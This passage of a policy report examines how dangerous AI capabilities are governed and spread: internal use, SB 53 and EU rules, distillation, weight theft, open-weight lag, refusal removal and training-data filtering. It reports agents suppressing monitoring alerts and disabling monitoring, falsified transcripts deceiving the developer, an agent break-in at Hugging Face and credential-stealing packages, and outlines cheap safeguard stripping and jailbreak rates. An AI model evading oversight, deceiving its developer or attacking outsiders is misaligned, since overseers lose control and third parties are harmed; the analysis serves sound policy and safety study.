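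The company's interests may also differ from the public's. Commey represents a private laboratory's payoff from a release policy as

profit − (χ × total harm)

where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account. If that share is a tenth, the laboratory gains from any choice that earns it $1 million and does less than $10 million of harm. Commey uses this formula for decisions about release, but the same incentive applies to internal use. A company gets the full benefit of faster research, while other people may bear much of the cost of an accident.

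People can also gain access to a withheld model without the developer's permission. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes reports that unauthorised users had gained access to it.

Withholding a dangerous model may still be the safer choice, even though it does little about the risks inside the company and makes them harder to see. A withheld model has far fewer users, the company knows who they are, and it can shut the model down. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights and paused some of its training. Nobody could have done that to copies people had already downloaded. Releasing the model would not have removed the internal risks, because OpenAI could have kept using it with reduced safeguards. It would also have let outsiders misuse it.

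Even with few human users, a developer can have far more AI activity than its staff can watch, as OpenAI did when it launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments. The company also has to notice a problem before it can shut anything down. Boone reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is sensible, but it only helps if the alert goes off. Outside victims also have trouble defending themselves. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's responders, and the programmer Simon Willison argues that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

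### What existing rules and evaluators can require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that mention internal use. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use such as a model getting around human oversight (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

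The state gets only the company's summary, without the underlying test results. The plan must also explain how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 never defines "extensively". Regulators cannot use the law to stop a company from running a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has very similar provisions on internal use but also requires large developers to register.

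SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the break-in may not count as one. Loss of control qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer qualifies only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to elicit deception. The falsified transcripts might meet this definition, since ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. But a company could easily argue that they did not show a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that public data do not confirm whether the research model was large enough for the law to cover. LawAI wants developers to report any autonomous cyberattack or escape from controls, even if it does no harm, and wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony. California's government is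 now preparing recommendations for changing the law.

OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious cybersecurity breaches. They have to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

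It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, covers models that never go on sale. Kwon and Casper think it covers most of them, because the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system for its own use in the EU. LawAI is less sure. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the European AI Office, but LawAI thinks the likely trigger was the involvement of a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July. The research model alone could not have triggered the duty to report. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

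Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than these laws require it to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian-language *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. These agreements let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Evaluators at both companies can embarrass a company by publishing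 what they find, but they have no legal power to make it stop using a model.

Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases. A proposal in Just Security would let regulators pause a dangerous model only once its developer wants to make it broadly available, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's tests in July. A blueprint from the advocacy group ARI would let the government ask a court to halt a system's development or internal use if other measures had failed. But the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only about two and a half days, according to California's complaint, so a court could have prevented it only if OpenAI had recognised the warning signs in May and told someone.

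## How a restricted capability becomes available elsewhere

If a court stopped one company from running a dangerous model, others could still get the same capability elsewhere. They could train their own model, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a rival company to publish a comparable open-weight model. A small terrorist group could probably only buy access through a middleman or download a published model. It could still benefit when others use the harder routes, because a company that has built or copied a capability may publish the resulting model.

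### Independent development

An organisation with enough chips, data and skilled researchers can train a model to do what the restricted one does. Only large companies and governments can afford to do this from scratch. A follower has an easier job than the pioneer because it knows the capability is achievable, can read published research, and often has a good model to start from.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, shows how quickly a follower can catch up. It released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the new model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 was then much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and it outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that it kept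 GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it first learns from a huge body of text.

Export controls on advanced chips can make this route slower and more expensive, but some companies may get the chips anyway. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls.

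### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Independent development also gets cheaper every year, because researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If C0 is the compute that a capability took when a model first reached it, and g is the yearly gain in training efficiency, then the compute needed t years later is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Suppose that g is 3 and that the first model to reach some capability took 10^26 operations (FLOP). A tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log 3 years, or about 2.1. The same capability then takes:

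- 10^26 FLOP at the start
- 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years
- 10^24 FLOP after about 4.2 years

The value of g is quite uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a tenfold fall in compute could take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text. The compute needed for hacking or virology may fall at a different rate, and the estimate leaves out post-training gains like Z.ai's. The formula counts operations, and chips perform more of these per dollar each year, so the price of a capability falls faster than the compute it needs.

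This is a problem for any rule with a fixed compute threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If g is 3, a developer could match a model at that threshold a year later with a third of the compute, and the law would not apply. To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous level every year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, which many more organisations can afford. A fixed threshold still covers the largest new models, so it suits a frontier target much better than a fixed-capability target.

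Running a model gets cheaper too. Toner thinks a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier AI within a year or less.

### Distillation

A company can avoid some of the work of developing a model by using a competitor's model to train its own. It sends the competitor's hosted model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anyone with an account can collect answers, but turning them into a strong model takes a good base model, computing power and people who know how to train it. A criminal gang would therefore gain little by trying this itself.

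Providers can slow distillation by finding and banning accounts that send unusual numbers of requests. Classifiers that block dangerous answers also help, because people can't train a model on answers they never received.

American officials made several accusations of distillation in 2026. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House described covert distillation campaigns by foreign actors. It said that the resulting models do not match the full performance of the originals but seem comparable on some benchmarks and cost a fraction as much. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

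None of this establishes how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The researchers' remarks about GLM-5.2 are a guess based on how fast it improved. The timing weakens the accusation about Kimi K3. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total because of the government's order in June. Moonshot could have collected many of Fable 5's answers in that time, but it would have had to add them late in Kimi K3's training.

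The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks and poorly at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so training examples made from its models' answers would include few of them. This is plausible, but Kimi K3 would show the same results if Moonshot had not trained it much on hacking. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes the White House's claim that distilled models are always weaker, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A developer can distil general ability from a hosted model and then train its own model in the dangerous skill. Classifiers can keep examples of that skill out of the distilled data, but they can't stop the developer's model from learning it through practice, and Z.ai's August release shows how much a model can learn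 this way.

### Theft and resale

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once, without the safeguards the provider runs outside the model. The thief has to break into the developer's computers or recruit an employee, copy a very large file without being detected, and find hardware to run it on.

The size of a model's weight file gives the developer some protection against theft. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the Kimi K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which are roughly its weights. If a secret American model is as large and each weight takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes 26 days, which gives security staff far more time to notice. The thief would then need about 35 Nvidia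 H100 chips just to hold the weights in memory.

A state intelligence agency can overcome these obstacles more easily than anyone else, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that companies can keep the strongest states out. But a state that steals a model has a strong reason to keep it secret. Theft could therefore eliminate a country's lead over a rival power without giving terrorists access to the model.

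Resale requires much less skill. A middleman opens an account that passes the provider's checks, then forwards other people's requests for a fee. The provider sees the middleman's identity and not the customer's. This gets around identity checks and regional bans, but the customer is still using the hosted model, with its classifiers and monitoring. The customer also loses access when the provider closes the account. Accounts with fewer safeguards, such as those OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, would be worth more to a reseller, so these programmes have to watch for shared logins as well as check credentials. There is little public evidence about how common resale is.

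### A rival's open release

An open-weight release is the easiest way to get a restricted capability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and was released under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Four H100 chips can hold the weights at one byte per parameter, and a few more provide working memory. Someone who can't afford to buy the chips can rent them.

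This route depends entirely on what the rival decides. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners access first, and then published them. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but withheld from the public, could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with similar abilities arrived five months later. They are writing for Anthropic about a competitor, but they cite a US government assessment that also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

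According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights in November. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on simulated corporate networks, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it still did about as well as the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. Breaking into a network takes many skills besides writing exploits, and Moonshot could not remove all of them without damaging the model's usefulness to legitimate programmers.

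### How far open-weight models lag behind

When a capability appears in closed models, whose weights are private, a restriction can keep it from the public at most until open-weight models catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of this lag for hacking. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking when they came out.

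AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in a website. A person with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten, and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

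The other test, "The Last Ones", measured whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

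Together, the results give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A 100-million-token run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are advertised prices, and AISI used other providers for the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts help little if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

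AISI acknowledges that its study probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders. The findings apply only to cyber capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate any lag in biology. They also can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose hacking skills had jumped in April.

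### The Kimi K3 evaluation and other estimates

A joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later in July showed how large that jump was. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 flaws found in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. The Decoder reports scores of 76.2% on average for the leading US models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

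A month before, Uren (2026) had argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made it pointless to restrict Mythos. The Kimi K3 scores show that this was premature, but by December it was much closer to being true. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on the easiest of AISI's new networks in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Mythos 5. Each of its successful attacks cost about $42. It also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 only came close. Neither model took over the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models have. Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would still succeed three times or fewer in about one in six sets of ten attempts.

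Other researchers have used broader indexes. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cyber index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. 4o4 AI describes a study that rated 291 tasks by how long they take human professionals. For general ability, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's main capabilities index, and CAISI (2026) combined the results of its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

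| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| 4o4 AI | Cyber tasks rated by human time | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | General | Best models since January | 4 months on average |
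| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because the tests measure different things. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On AISI's networks, it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released 148 days earlier. Similarly, Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability but scored less than half as high as the leading models on ExploitBench. A government that relied on a general index would expect dangerous hacking skills to spread sooner than they have.

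The lag is also larger on long tasks than on short ones. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 had technical depth comparable to Opus 4.6's on bounded tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a suite that requires a sustained attack, and Opus 4.6 did better there.

Developers can also train for a test if they know what is in it. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. If CAISI relied more on private tests, that may explain why its figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is so high. Private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do on a problem it has never seen.

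A lag measured in months depends on both the difference in scores and how fast closed models were improving. Edwards and Emberson's lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on their index. If closed models had improved half as fast over that period, the same 8 points would have been a lag of eight months. The lag can therefore shrink because closed models have sped up, even if the difference in scores is unchanged.

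Finally, the measured lag depends on which dates are compared. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 because a month passed without a better open-weight model. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, a lag counted from the first day of internal use would be longer.

### Why a lag is not the time an attacker needs

If the best downloadable models are six months behind the best closed ones, how long an attacker has to wait depends on what the attack needs, and most attackers don't need the best model. An attacker can already download a model that does what closed models could do eight months ago, but may have to wait about five months for one that does something closed models first managed last month.

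When developers fix a browser flaw, they often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the correction to the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for Firefox. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's users are exposed to such exploits between the published fix and the update, and the existence of better closed models doesn't change that.

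Many criminals don't need the most capable models. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, sees no increase in attacks that use previously unknown flaws, and thinks this is because criminals still make enough money from flaws that are several years old. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most cybercrime, and that a moderately good model run privately could help criminals with many parts of their work at once. Saxe therefore worries more about GLM-5.2 than about the far more capable Mythos.

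An attacker may also need more time than the lag suggests. AISI warns that success on its simulated networks does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended one. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only once in ten runs, and a real victim might notice the failed attempts. Criminals also have to set up the model, connect it to their tools and learn what it does badly. Unlike a state that has stolen a closed model's weights, anyone who depends on open-weight models has to wait again each time the best closed models jump ahead. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the abilities of today's best closed models to become available in open-weight ones in 2027.

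## What is lost when a model's weights are published

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights often hosts the model first. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* on 16 July 2026, offered the model through its own apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. For the next eleven days, Moonshot could monitor requests, ban accounts, change the model or call off the release. When it published the weights on 27 July, it gave up nearly all of this control.

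### From upload to private use

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer suspend or recall the model. It can delete the files it uploaded to a site such as Hugging Face, but not the copies on other people's computers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

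Other people then make compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. The developer can't update these copies. It can publish a better version, but an attacker who benefits from a flaw has no reason to install it. The developer's test results also may not apply to the compressed versions. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, ran a version with 8 bits per weight instead of 16 for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It repeated some of Z.ai's own tests to check that compression had not made the model worse.

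Some people also retrain the model, for instance to improve its command of a language or to remove its refusals, and publish the result for others to modify again. Several people in different countries may modify a model in turn. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes it harder to decide who is responsible for harm, and that any one contributor could insert a hidden backdoor. They also report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

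Finally, when someone runs a copy on a private computer, the developer never sees the requests. UK AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. People can still install a classifier next to an open-weight model. In 2026 the French company Mistral released one called Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Such a classifier helps a school control what its pupils do with a model, but an attacker running the same model can leave the classifier out.

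### Why trained refusals can be removed

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text. The developer usually then trains it to refuse dangerous requests, using far fewer examples. This later training changes how the model responds to a request but leaves intact most of the knowledge needed to answer it.

Anyone who has the weights can continue the training, using new examples to push the model back towards answering requests the developer trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make this expensive.

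*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while training it for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Most attackers don't have to do any training, because they can download a copy that someone else has already altered. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face carries thousands of "uncensored" variants of advanced open-weight models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. One person can pay that and share the altered model with everybody.

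### How well GLM's safeguards worked

In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it on hacking. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

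CAISI got more mixed results from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit without an openly malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

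The two evaluations probably got different results because their requests were worded differently. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to recognise requests that sound criminal, and a hacker can easily avoid sounding criminal. Neither result depends on tampering with the model. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Even if GLM-5.2 had refused every request, an attacker could have switched to an uncensored copy. Better refusals would mainly have stopped casual users and people who use the unmodified model through a hosting company.

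Z.ai used the two-week delay before it published GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the safety controls, Axios reported at the time. The extra work achieved little. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In Anthropic's analysis, cited by Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw nearly as often as Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had withheld. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

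Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the comparison may make Claude look better than it is. Hosting a model doesn't guarantee good safeguards. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But because xAI and Google host these models, they can fix the flaws for every user at once.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

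If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals would not expose that knowledge. Developers can try to keep a model from learning it by filtering the training text.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main experiment on this idea. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and, for some of them, filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text. They then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The filtered models resisted all but one of the attacks better than models with other kinds of protection did. Harmless further training on Wikipedia articles did not give them the missing knowledge.

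The exception was an attack on the model's internal processing, which was surprisingly effective when the researchers tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A more practical weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, so an attacker who connects it to a search engine or pastes in the relevant papers gets back part of what the filter removed. The attacks were also small compared with normal training, since 300 million tokens is only 0.03% of a trillion. A state laboratory could train on far more, though a lone attacker probably could not.

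According to Casper and colleagues, filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the models, but also removed many harmless documents. A developer may not find out that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

Their review finds that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not produce durable safeguards when it targets simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or only a niche scientific topic. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need much stricter filters, or whether they could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

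Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering, the most promising technical safeguard. Defenders of a network have to understand how attackers break into it, so a filter that removed offensive knowledge would also remove much of the defensive knowledge. The open-weight models that worry governments most at present are good at hacking, so filtering helps least with the clearest danger.

### Training a model to resist tampering

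Developers can also try to protect a finished model. Some methods aim to make it "unlearn" a subject. Others disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce dangerous material, and are meant to keep working even if someone trains the model further.

*Deep Ignorance* compared two methods of the second kind with data filtering. Both methods lost much of their effect when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a user could remove much of the protection by accident. Combining them with filtering gave stronger protection than filtering alone, which suggests that they are useful additions to filtering but should not be relied on by themselves.

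Removing one narrow skill may not be enough either. Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at breaking into simulated networks after Moonshot had weakened its ability to write exploits. Özcan and colleagues note two objections from critics of such methods, that they damage useful abilities and that people can get round them. But Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on these methods, and want developers who publish weights to spend much more on them.

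Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in making open-weight models safer, a number that shows how young the field is. The problems cover training data, resistance to tampering, testing, staged release, and tracing what happens to a model after its release. Researchers often can't tell which versions of a model people use, or for what. Tracing would help them find out, though it would not stop anyone from misusing the model.

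### Attacking the model before release

Since a developer can't stop people from retraining a published model, it can retrain the model itself before release to see how dangerous the result is. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, after delaying the release for extra safety testing. Its researchers trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The leading models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But two open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological capability,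 though not substantially more than existing models offered, and published the weights.

This was a more serious test than most open-weight developers have reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker, so its failure to produce something much more dangerous is some evidence that attackers would fail too.

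OpenAI compared its model with what was already available, but this standard gets looser with every release. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher on a dangerous skill than the best one before it, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, yet after ten releases the best score has risen by 20 points. Özcan and colleagues call this a moving target and want shared standards for when a model is too dangerous to publish.

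The result also depends on which attacker the testers assume. A person with a weekend and $1,000 will get less out of a model than a state programme with years to work. Zhang finds that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Any test may also miss something. If a developer discovers two months after release that its hosted model is helping attackers in an unexpected way, it can fix or withdraw the model, and most of the harm stops. With an open-weight model, the harm continues until defences improve or a better open-weight model makes it irrelevant. A tampering method invented in 2028 will work on weights published in 2026. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety before release, but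 the available tests are better at finding danger than at ruling it out.

### The hardware needed to use a downloaded model

Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The Kimi K3 weights are free on Hugging Face, but Moonshot recommends running them on 64 or more accelerators (chips designed for AI), according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The columnist Kuaidao Qingyi (2026) estimates in the Chinese-language *My Boss Asked Me to Deploy the Free K3* that the hardware costs more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million, and draws nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can provide.

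A model's memory needs follow from its size:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which saves computation. It doesn't save much memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to be loaded. The table shows the minimum hardware needed to hold each model's weights. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and running a model takes some memory beyond what its weights occupy.

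| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Size of weights | Hardware to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 2.8 trillion | Mostly 4 | 1.56 TB | 20 H100s |
| Kimi K3 compressed further (hypothetical) | 2.8 trillion | 2 | 0.7 TB | 9 H100s |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 8 | 320 GB | 4 H100s |
| DeepSeek R1, 32B version | 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | A desktop computer with 32 GB |
| DeepSeek R1, 14B version | 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | A laptop with 16 GB |

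The cost keeps individuals, most small companies and small terrorist groups from owning a machine that can run Kimi K3. It also excludes many university researchers and hospitals. States, large companies and well-funded criminal groups can still afford one. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips can run the equally large successor, so export controls on American chips may not stop Chinese users.

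An attacker could also rent the hardware. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting all 64 chips would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day, which a ransomware gang could afford but a curious teenager could not. Moonshot's figure of 64 is for a service with many customers, and a single user could manage with fewer.

Paying a company that already runs the model is cheaper still. *Moonshot Claims Kimi K3 Is a Model "Everyone Can Use"* (Zhang Fengjing, 2026, in Chinese) reports that several foreign hosting platforms, including Fireworks, Together AI and DigitalOcean, supported Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. These companies can monitor and ban their customers, so some control remains over people who use the model this way. But each company chooses its own safeguards, and Moonshot can't ban a customer from another company's service.

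Smaller versions of a published model weaken the hardware barrier further. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, says that volunteers' compressed versions of Kimi K3 still need several data-centre chips. Distilled versions can be far smaller. When DeepSeek published its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, it also released distilled versions with 1.5 to 70 billion. The Chinese technology site ifanr, in *The Biggest Benefit of Open-Sourcing Kimi K3 Is Not That You Can Download It* (2026), says that most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home were running one of these, and that a single Mac mini could handle the version with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Just holding Kimi K3 in memory would take at least 25 Mac minis.

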